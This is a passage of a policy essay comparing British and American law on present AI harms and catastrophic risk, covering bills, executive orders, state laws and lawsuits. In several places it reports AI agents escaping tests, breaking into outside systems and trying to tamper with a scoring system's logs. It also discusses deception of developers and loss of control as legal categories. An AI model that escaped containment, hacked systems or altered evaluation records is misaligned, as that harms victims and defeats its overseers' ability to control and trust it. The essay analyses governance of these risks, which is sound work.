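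If a frontier model escaped from a test and copied files from a British company, only someone who knew that the access was unauthorised could be convicted of hacking under the Computer Misuse Act 1990. Engineers who believed their model was contained would not have known this. The company could sue the developer for negligence, but nobody knows how a court would apply the ordinary rules to an AI agent. AISI could ask to examine the model, but the developer could refuse.

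| Who can… | Hiring program | Escaped model |
|---|---|---|
| make the developer test it before release? | Nobody | Nobody |
| make the developer report a failure to the government? | Nobody | Nobody |
| order people to stop using it? | The data-protection regulator, if it misuses personal data | Nobody, short of emergency powers |
| compensate the victims? | Employment tribunal | Civil courts, if the developer was negligent |

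The Civil Contingencies Act 2004 lets ministers make temporary emergency regulations when something threatens serious damage to human welfare. These powers would be of little use against a model running in an American data centre. In September 2026, peers called for a purpose-made "AI kill switch" (Kelly, 2026, *An AI kill switch ‘only solves half the problem’ with national security*).

After OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, Chi Onwurah, who chairs the Commons science committee, wrote to the government about some of these gaps. In her letter of 4 September, the House of Commons' *AI safety and ARIA governance* (2026), she asked which reporting rules covered such incidents and whether voluntary commitments were still enough. She also objected that Matt Clifford, a former AI adviser to the prime minister, had taken a lobbying job at Anthropic while still chairing ARIA, a public body that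 funds research. An arrangement that relies on cooperation between officials and companies is especially vulnerable to conflicts of interest, because it has few legal duties to fall back on.

### A ban on superintelligence

On 8 September, the day Coxon resigned from Anthropic, the Labour MP Alex Sobel introduced the Artificial Superintelligence Bill, which would prohibit "the development, deployment and operation of artificial superintelligence systems". He used the Ten Minute Rule, which lets an MP outside the government make a short speech in favour of a new law (Stan, 2026, *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no*). Bills introduced this way seldom pass without ministers' help.

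Three days later, more than 70 MPs and peers from several parties asked Andy Burnham, who had become prime minister in July, to support the bill. They included 15 former ministers and Robin Butler, a former head of the civil service. They also wanted him to use Britain's 2027 presidency of the G20 group of large economies to seek an international agreement. The government replied that the bill was not the right approach.

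A British ban would do little by itself, since the companies closest to building superintelligence do most of their work elsewhere. The signatories acknowledge this by asking for an agreement. A ban also needs a test that developers can apply before they finish a system, but "superintelligence" describes what the finished system can do. Lawmakers could instead ban training above a certain amount of computing power, but that limit would have the same weakness as the AI Act's threshold.

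Sobel also chairs the Joint Committee on Human Rights, which published its report on discrimination, privacy and redress six days after he introduced his bill. In the committee's announcement, *Wide-ranging AI Bill needed to address severe human rights risks* (2026), he called for a single AI regulator with power to enforce the rules. He evidently hasn't been distracted from present harms by his fear of superintelligence, though he is only one MP.

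Kanishka Narayan, the minister for AI, responded to the campaign at Labour's conference by saying that Britain had already effectively banned superintelligence. His reasons, as Breese (2026) reports in *UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety*, were that Britain lacked the energy and data centres to build it and that copyright law made it illegal to develop a frontier language model in the country. He therefore saw no point in "a bill for the sake of doing a bill".

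A shortage of electricity isn't a ban, and the government is trying to end the shortage because it wants more data centres. The copyright argument is also weak. John Buyers, a lawyer at CMS, told Breese that Narayan was "overstating the position under English law". Developers can train on material they own or have licensed. If they use other people's work without permission, the owners can usually sue, but the developers are unlikely to have committed a crime.

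Developers can also train their models in another country. Getty Images sued Stability AI in London over an image generator, but dropped its complaint about training because it had no evidence that the training took place in Britain. Because copyright law is about where data comes from, it could stop someone training a harmless model on copied novels but allow a superintelligence trained on licensed ones.

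### The measures of 12 October

By mid-October Narayan sounded readier to legislate. In a speech covered by Woollacott (2026), in *UK's AI minister promises greater safeguards*, he said it was "likely, if not inevitable" that Britain would suffer a major attack like a recent breach of Australian healthcare systems. The Cabinet Office's *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (2026) set out the government's response:

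- It would expand two pilot projects in which frontier AI had helped to find and fix more than 1,000 possible weaknesses in government systems.
- AISI and the National Cyber Security Centre would work out how to respond to a major incident involving AI agents, which might spread faster than the emergencies governments usually plan for.
- Officials would look at how companies could report serious AI incidents and near misses.
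- Ministers would explore using the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill to protect hospitals, utilities and other essential services from AI, including AI that evades human oversight.

Only the pilot projects were far advanced. The other measures were commitments to study or prepare for a problem, and none placed a new duty on developers that day. Near-miss reporting could be the most valuable of them, because an agent that escapes without doing damage may reveal the same fault as one that shuts down a hospital. Narayan also told companies not to release systems whose risks they couldn't control. That advice would not have prevented the break-ins of July 2026, which happened during tests.

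A week later, on 19 October, the government went further and proposed an amendment to the bill that would help it learn how AI-related cyber incidents happen and prevent them from recurring, according to Telecompaper's *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats*. Smith (2026), in *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms*, describes a much broader clause. On Smith's reading, ministers could inspect AI companies anywhere in the world, test their systems, require them to run their own tests and penalise those that refused.

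The clause would reach foreign companies through their British customers. If an electricity company used an American model, the government could treat the model's developer as a critical supplier. A developer with no such customers would presumably not be covered, however dangerous its model. Much would also depend on the secondary legislation that ministers plan to write after consulting the industry.

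*UK government seeks powers to secretly block risky tech suppliers* (Martin, 2026) reports that amendments from August would let ministers order companies in sectors such as energy, health and data centres to stop buying from a supplier or to disable its products. Ministers would not have to name the supplier publicly. An order could remove a dangerous model from British hospitals, but the developer could still run it abroad.

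Smith complained that Parliament would have almost no time to examine the clause on AI companies. MPs considered the Lords' amendments on 24 November, according to Business Quarter's *Cyber notification rules raise communications challenges* (2026), but the bill had not become law by the end of that month. The bill would require essential services, data centres and managed IT providers to report serious attacks within 24 hours. It is about security, so nothing in these proposals would help the women the hiring program rejects.

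### The committee's ten gaps

The Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee opened an inquiry in October by questioning former employees of OpenAI and Anthropic, then put their evidence to representatives of four AI companies. It published *Guardrails for growth* (2026) on 18 November, arguing that safety rules would help the economy because people and businesses won't adopt AI they don't trust. The report identifies ten gaps in British rules, which affect the hiring program and the escaped model differently.

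| Gap | Where it matters |
|---|---|
| No definition of the harms to prevent or the risks to accept | Both cases |
| No legal right of access to models | Mainly the escaped model |
| No independent check of companies' safety claims | Both |
| Weak controls on training, containment and internal use | The escaped model |
| No duty to produce evidence of safety before release | The hiring program, if the duty covered ordinary software |
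| No compulsory incident reporting | Both |
| No power to restrict or halt deployment | Both |
| Weak safeguards for irreversible releases | Neither; this concerns models that anyone can download and keep |
| Poor arrangements for liability and compensation | Both |
| Too little protection for whistleblowers | Both |

The committee recommends five approaches and warns that none would be enough alone. Parliament would pass specific laws against known risks, place a general duty on AI developers to prevent harm, give people enforceable digital rights, and make it a crime to use models for harm. The government would also seek an international convention on AI safety.

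The general duty depends on filling the first gap, because developers can't know what to prevent until somebody defines harm. The MPs mostly emphasise security risks: misuse, loss of control, cyber-attacks and biological weapons. But they don't limit the duty to these, and they argue that the government, which answers to Parliament, should decide which risks society accepts. As they summarise it, the duty could cover both discrimination and an escaped agent, but the proposed digital rights seem better suited to discrimination because they would give each victim a remedy. The committee therefore includes present and catastrophic harms in one strategy without clearly putting them under one duty.

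British safety law offers a precedent for a single duty. Under the Health and Safety at Work Act 1974, employers must protect people from harm as far as is reasonably practicable, whether the danger is a slippery floor or a chemical plant explosion. Sites that store large amounts of dangerous chemicals must follow extra rules, and the largest must send regulators a detailed safety report. An AI law could work similarly, with one duty for every developer and stricter requirements for frontier models. Such a law would be harder to enforce, because engineers know much more about how chemical plants fail than about how AI agents do.

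### For and against a statute

The case for legislation rests largely on AISI's reliance on voluntary cooperation. The committee admires AISI but stresses that it "is not a regulator". Companies can withhold a new model or an incident report, and if AISI thinks a model is unsafe and its developer disagrees, the developer's view prevails. This weakness matters most when a company is under pressure to release something quickly and so has the most reason to stop cooperating.

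AISI's assessment has become more urgent. On 29 November, its directors told the Prime Minister that, though highly uncertain, they believed AI's capabilities "could advance faster than the ability to oversee and control them" (de Zoete and Burnikell, 2026, *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute*). The Straits Times reports that AISI found "significant limitations" in current safety methods and no reliable proof that they would work on more powerful systems (*Britain's Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action*, 2026).

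Burnham read from the letter to a committee of MPs the next day. He also said that more AI-assisted cyber-attacks had been reported in November than in the previous six months combined, according to the transcript in *Today's AI debate with Andy Burnham* (Byrne, 2026). *We need to draw a line in the sand* (Prime Minister's Office, 2026) lists the four principles he proposed: people must be able to control AI and step in when it goes wrong, developers must be open about risks and report incidents quickly, independent experts must be able to check their work, and AI must serve the public good. He wants the G20 to agree a "Manchester Compact" based on these principles in 2027.

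Liam Byrne, who chairs the business committee, welcomed the principles but asked whether companies would follow them, given that Anthropic had redacted much of METR's evidence. Burnham answered that people in the industry were asking governments to intervene. That is encouraging, but they may still resist a rule that delays one of their own models.

Opponents of a statute can point to Britain's weak bargaining position. Smith notes that the country depends on American and Chinese models, including for finding the security flaws that attackers exploit. A company that disliked British rules could release its models there late or not at all. Smith cites research by the Centre for the Governance of AI, which found that, compared with the US, companies delayed or withheld 7% of releases in the UK and 11% in the EU.

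Those figures don't show that a frontier AI law would do serious harm. Britain had no such law, so something else must have caused its 7%. Even if the AI Act accounted for the whole difference between Britain and the EU, copying it would affect about four more releases in every hundred. The harm could still be serious if one of those four was the best available tool for repairing hospital networks.

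A statute might also fix the wrong rules in place. A law drafted when Labour made its promise in 2024 could easily have covered only released models, and so not the incidents of July 2026. Compulsion might also make companies more guarded with AISI, whose staff learn a good deal from informal cooperation. In a letter to Byrne on 23 September, Narayan (2026) promised to keep "the full range of potential interventions under consideration".

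These objections are stronger against a power to halt models than against a duty to report incidents and allow testing. Developers that already cooperate would lose little under such a duty, and AISI would keep its access if they stopped cooperating. The duty should also apply to anyone who runs unfiltered frontier models, including AISI, whose tests led to attacks on outsiders in July. A power to halt is harder to design because ministers would have to decide quickly on uncertain evidence, and much of the activity they might want to stop would be in California.

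## How the United States handles near-term and long-term risks

For almost fifteen months, one federal executive order covered both near-term and long-term AI risks in the United States. President Joe Biden signed it on 30 October 2023, two days before the Bletchley summit, and Donald Trump revoked it on the day he returned to office. Federal policy on dangerous AI has since narrowed mostly to cybersecurity, and states have passed some laws on catastrophes and others on everyday harms.

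### From one executive order to several

*Executive Order 14110* (Federal Register, 2023) opens by listing fraud, discrimination, disinformation, lost jobs and threats to national security together. Its eight principles include safety, support for workers, civil rights and privacy. The order also defines a category of large general-purpose models that could seriously threaten security or public health. Such a model might help non-experts make biological weapons, enable powerful cyber-attacks, or permit "the evasion of human control or oversight" through deception. Developers that trained models with more than 10^26 calculations had to report the training and the results of safety tests to the government.

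Any president can cancel a predecessor's executive order, and Trump cancelled Biden's on 20 January 2025, according to CounselStack's *15 U.S.C. Chapter 119*. Three days later he signed a new order, published in the Federal Register (2025), directing his advisers to review everything agencies had done under Biden's order and to write an action plan.

*America's AI Action Plan* followed in July 2025. Its three pillars were faster innovation, more infrastructure, and international diplomacy and security, according to New Space Economy's *Trump Signs Executive Order to Promote Advanced AI Innovation and Cybersecurity* (2026). The plan recommended removing references to misinformation and diversity from the government's guidance on AI risk, but it also recommended testing frontier models for national security risks and researching how to control AI systems. So Trump dropped much of Biden's agenda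 on present harms but kept some of the technical work relevant to long-term harms.

The order that Trump signed on 2 June 2026 is narrower still. Under the Federal Register's *Executive Order 14409* (2026), the National Security Agency (NSA) uses classified tests of hacking ability to decide which models count as "covered frontier models". Developers can voluntarily give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before they release it to other trusted partners. An earlier draft proposed 90 days, according to Defense One's *Trump signs business-friendlier version of AI executive order* (2026). The final order rules out using these provisions to create a compulsory licence or approval process.

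The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* points out that some of the tasks resemble those in Biden's order. But the new category would exclude a model that could design a biological virus but not hack anything, as well as one whose only dangerous skill was deceiving its developer. The new order doesn't address discrimination. Access shortly before release would come too late if a model escaped while its developer was still testing it.

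### California, New York and catastrophic risk

California's *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act*, usually called SB 53, has been in force since January 2026. It applies to developers that have trained, or started training, a model using more than 10^26 calculations, ten times the EU's threshold. Most of its duties apply only to developers with annual revenue above $500 million.

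The law defines *catastrophic risk* as a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in damage (CounselStack reproduces the text). The harm must come from a single incident in which the model does one of three things:

- helps someone create or release a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon
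- carries out a cyber-attack or a serious crime, such as murder or theft, without meaningful human oversight
- evades the control of its developer or user.

Loss of control therefore counts if it could cause harm on this scale. The $1 billion threshold is tiny next to an existential catastrophe, and a thousandth of the $1 trillion in Carlsmith's estimate. A low threshold makes sense in a law meant to catch danger early, since a violent takeover would cause more than $1 billion in damage long before it succeeded. Gradual disempowerment might never meet the definition, because it needn't involve any single incident.

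Large developers must publish a framework explaining how they identify dangerous capabilities and reduce the risks, and then follow it. They must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from using models internally. The EU's rules on internal use are uncertain. Developers have 15 days to report a critical safety incident, or 24 hours if it puts lives in imminent danger.

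The definition of an incident is much narrower than that of a risk. Loss of control counts only if it kills or injures someone. Deception counts even if no one is hurt, but only if a model deceives its developer to get around controls, outside a test designed to provoke this, and in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. The maximum penalty is $1 million per violation. For a developer with revenue of $20 billion, that is 0.005% of revenue, compared with a maximum of 3% under the AI Act.

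New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. The legislature originally set the threshold at 100 deaths or serious injuries, but Governor Kathy Hochul negotiated amendments that brought the law close to California's, including on loss of control. Developers will have 72 hours to report an incident. Fines can reach $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. Illinois legislators also passed a frontier-safety bill in 2026, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*.

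Neither California's law nor New York's limits how much risk a company may take, so a developer can comply by publishing a weak framework and following it. Both laws may also fail to cover powerful models, since most of the Claude models released in 2026 were apparently trained with too little computing power to count legally as "frontier models".

### Present harms and the fight over state laws

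States have passed many more laws about harms that AI already causes. Illinois bans employers from using AI that discriminates and requires them to tell workers when they use AI in decisions such as hiring. Colorado passed a broad law against algorithmic discrimination in 2024, then postponed it. California requires companies that run companion chatbots to adopt procedures for users who mention suicide, and lets people sue if a violation harms them.

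Many states have laws against sexual deepfakes. The federal Take It Down Act of 2025 made it a crime to publish intimate images of people without their consent, including AI fakes. In January 2026 the Senate passed a bill that would let victims sue those responsible, according to Steptoe's *Federal AI Legislative Tracker* (2026).

These laws apply to small companies as well as large ones, and several give victims a remedy. SB 53 applies to a few developers, and only California's attorney general can seek its penalties.

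Federal politicians have tried several times to override state rules. In May 2025 the House of Representatives voted for a ten-year moratorium on most state regulation of AI, but the Senate removed it by 99 votes to 1. In December Trump ordered the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. In the order, he singled out Colorado's anti-discrimination law, saying it might force AI models to give false answers.

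The next attempt, a draft called the Great American AI Act from the Republican Jay Obernolte and the Democrat Lori Trahan, would instead have overridden state laws on the development of AI models for three years (Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026)). ArcaMax reports that the draft spared laws on how people use AI. Illinois could have kept its rules on AI in hiring, but the frontier-safety laws in California and New York would have been overridden.

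There is a reasonable case for this division, provided Congress replaces the state laws with something at least as strong. A hiring program affects applicants in a particular place, but a frontier model is the same in every state, and its developer gains little from writing a different safety report for each one.

### The two cases under American law

Suppose a Californian bank uses the hiring program that marks down women. Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964 prohibits sex discrimination, including through neutral-looking tests that screen out women without a good business reason. Under federal guidelines, a selection rate below four-fifths of the highest group's is a warning sign. If the program passes 30% of men and 18% of women, the women's rate is three-fifths of the men's, which is below that threshold.

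In April 2025 Trump told federal agencies to give such cases of unintentional discrimination low priority. The applicant can still sue, but as in Britain, she first has to suspect that something went wrong. California's own employment law requires the bank to keep data from automated hiring systems for four years. She may also be able to sue the program's developer. In 2024 a federal judge in California let a rejected applicant pursue a claim that Workday, which supplies hiring software, had acted as an agent of employers.

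If a frontier model escapes from a test and copies a company's files, federal hacking law is of little help because, like Britain's, it punishes only people who break in knowingly or intentionally. The order of June 2026 directs prosecutors to pursue people who use AI for hacking, but does not change this requirement.

California law offers more recourse. The attorney general could seek a penalty if the developer had broken its own published framework. The victim could sue for negligence, and under a rule in force since January 2026, the developer could not argue in its defense that the AI acted autonomously. But the developer wouldn't have to report the escape as a loss of control, because nobody was hurt.

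OpenAI's agents come closer to the legal threshold because they tried to tamper with a scoring system's logs during a test meant to measure hacking. That could count as deceiving the developer, but the state would still have to show that the attempt revealed a materially higher risk of catastrophe.

| | Discriminatory hiring program | Escaped frontier model |
|---|---|---|
| Main federal law | Civil Rights Act | Computer Fraud and Abuse Act |
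| Main Californian law | Fair Employment and Housing Act | SB 53 |
| Duty to report the failure | None | Only after injury, catastrophic harm or serious deception |
| Victim's remedy | Discrimination claim | Negligence claim |
| Main obstacle | Discovering the bias | Harm too small to meet the definitions |

### The FRONTIER Act

Obernolte and Trahan introduced the leading frontier-safety bill, the FRONTIER Act, on 23 July 2026, two days after OpenAI disclosed an escape. Erin Houchin, a Republican sponsor, said in a release from Trahan's office that an escape like that "shouldn't stay behind closed doors".

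The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) uses most of California's definition of catastrophic risk, including the thresholds of 50 people and $1 billion. It drops the condition that made California's reporting rule narrow, so any loss of control of a frontier model would count as a critical safety incident. The duties depend on a developer's size over the previous three years.

| Developer | Revenue | Spending on AI development | Main additional duties |
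|---|---|---|---|
| Any frontier developer | Any | Any | Report on each new model; report incidents |
| Large | Over $50 million | At least $1 billion | Publish and follow a safety framework; annual audit |
| Very large | Over $5 billion | At least $10 billion | Continuing assessment by a licensed outside verifier |

A company must pass both the revenue and the spending thresholds to enter a higher tier. A start-up that spent $5 billion developing AI and sold nothing would therefore avoid the framework and the audit, even though an intelligence explosion could begin in such a company.

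The bill's most important provision would let the Secretary of Commerce suspend a model's development, release or internal use if the model posed an imminent catastrophic risk (Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, *Section-by-Section Summary*, 2026). A provisional order would last up to 45 days and a final one up to 90, with renewal only on fresh evidence. The developer could demand a hearing, at which the government would have to justify the order. Violating an order could cost $10 million a day. Unlike the AI Act, the bill clearly covers models that a company has never sold.

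Verifiers would judge whether a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, considering the likelihood and size of each. This is workable for a cyber-attack but very hard for extinction. If a verifier put the chance of a model killing everyone at one in a million, the expected toll would be 8,000 deaths, or around $100 billion at about $13 million a life, which is roughly the figure American transport officials use. If the verifier put the chance at one in 10,000, the expected loss would be around $10 trillion. A model worth $1 trillion to society would pass on the first estimate and fail on the second, and experts' estimates differ by more than this factor of 100.

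The bill also keeps the threshold of 10^26 calculations. Officials could raise it but not lower it, although training is becoming more efficient.

In exchange for these federal duties, the bill would stop states from imposing their own rules on frontier developers' safety reports, audits and incident reporting. The summary lists California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act as targets. States could keep their laws on how people use AI and their general laws, such as those against discrimination.

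LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) lists the bill as pending in committee. Senate negotiators have worked on another proposal, which would override state laws, give AI companies a duty of care and let the government block unsafe models (Stan, 2026, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*). The current Congress ends on 3 January 2027, and any bill it hasn't passed will have to be reintroduced. Democrats, who won control of Congress in November, have stressed the need to regulate AI.

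### A ban on superintelligence

The independent senator Bernie Sanders and the Democratic congressman Greg Casar want to go much further. Their bill, unveiled on 23 September, would ban superintelligence and pause advanced AI development until a new cabinet-level agency had rules in place. Individuals who broke the ban could go to prison for up to 20 years, and companies would face what the sponsors call "the corporate death penalty".

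Sanders and Casar's proposed *Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act* defines superintelligence as AI that matches or exceeds human performance across a broad range of tasks, or that could easily be modified to do so. Most people in the dispute would call that AGI. The definition also includes any system that could plan and carry out "the disempowerment of humanity", which is the central fear in the debate.

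The bill also bans systems with "precursor" characteristics that could lead to superintelligence, and it lists six. *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026), in the libertarian magazine Reason, objects that such systems already exist. One listed characteristic is the capacity to automate or greatly accelerate AI research, and another is the ability to hack into computers. The sponsors themselves said that today's models can automate research and hack into computers. The article adds that the criminal penalties cover reckless violations as well as intentional ones.

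This is a fair criticism of the drafting, though supporters may see stopping today's most capable models as the purpose. As with the British bill, the difficulty is deciding how early to intervene.

Casar has since suggested a shorter bill that would ban only recursive self-improvement, which he thinks some Republicans might support. Congress would have to define the term carefully. Under Ord's broad definition, a ban would stop AI companies from using AI to write their code. A limit on the share of research that AI leads would be more precise, but the best available measurement, Anthropic's figure of 26%, relies on ratings by the company's own model.

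The Republican Josh Hawley and the Democrat Richard Blumenthal have proposed a bill that would first have the Department of Energy test advanced systems for scheming and loss of control, and assess whether they could become superintelligent. MIRI welcomes the bill in *The Hawley-Blumenthal AI Risk Evaluation Act*, and notes that it leaves even nationalisation open as a response.

### Anthropic's proposals and regulatory capture

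In October Politico published a confidential bill that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress. Safety advocates considered it weaker than the FRONTIER Act. It would not have required outside evaluators to have a licence, and the government could have blocked a model only after proving an imminent catastrophic risk to a court. The bill would also have overridden some state laws. Anthropic conceded that the wording of this provision was "not precise enough" and promised to rewrite it.

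In November, Amodei went further in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, proposing compulsory risk assessments, outside testing, evaluators working inside the laboratories, and government power to block risky training. He opposes a general pause, but he wanted developers to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build its successor. This delay would lengthen what Ord calls the generation time, which could keep an intelligence explosion from accelerating while still allowing progress.

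Sacks called the plan "regulatory capture", as he had called Amodei's appeal in September. The leaked draft gives the charge some support, because it is reasonable to be suspicious of a company that asks for regulation and then drafts a mild version that protects it from stricter state laws. The charge is less convincing against the November plan, which would delay Anthropic's own strongest models. The FRONTIER Act also places its heaviest duties on the largest companies rather than their smaller competitors.

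The administration's broader objection is that regulation would slow American companies and help China. Trump's June order refers to a refusal "to stifle this innovation with overly burdensome regulation". This objection is a serious argument against a national pause, because Chinese developers could ignore it, but a weak argument against reporting an escaped agent, which takes a few employees a few days. According to Veiga, Trump himself has accepted that some regulation is necessary.

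### Using consumer law against extinction

On 12 November four non-profits, including the consumer group Public Citizen, filed a lawsuit in San Francisco against Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI business. They want a judge to stop the companies from developing or deploying new frontier models (Swenson, 2026, *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models*). No court had ruled on the claims by the next day, when Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofits Sue OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta to Freeze Frontier AI* (2026) described the case.

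The suit relies on California's Unfair Competition Law, which bans unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices and is better known from disputes over misleading advertising. The plaintiffs argue that recursive self-improvement and the development of AGI or superintelligence violate this law. Private plaintiffs can't win damages under it, but they can ask for an injunction, which suits the aim of preventing extinction.

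Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) cites both present and future harms. It starts with OpenAI's escaped agents, then alleges that AI agents gained access to an Australian government healthcare database, tried to hack a university library and sent a false report to the Philadelphia police. The plaintiffs also quote the companies' executives on the danger of catastrophe. Some critics believe the executives exaggerated that danger to make their products sound powerful. If they did, the companies could now lose the right to build those products because of the exaggeration.

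The plaintiffs must first show that they have themselves lost money or property, and the risk of a future extinction does not meet that requirement. California's Supreme Court made this easier for organisations in 2023, when it held that diverting staff time to counter the disputed practice can count as such a loss. The judge would then have to decide whether the practices are unlawful or unfair, and might conclude that legislators should decide the future of a whole industry. The incidents would more easily justify a narrower order, such as one requiring better containment during tests, than a freeze on all new models.

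Plaintiffs had already sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceX's AI business in September with the opposite complaint, alleging that the companies had illegally agreed to slow down and that this could harm paying subscribers (Scripps News' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (2026)). Competition law makes it risky for rivals to agree to slow down, even for safety. Congress could remove that risk by requiring all of them to slow down, or by exempting safety agreements from the law.
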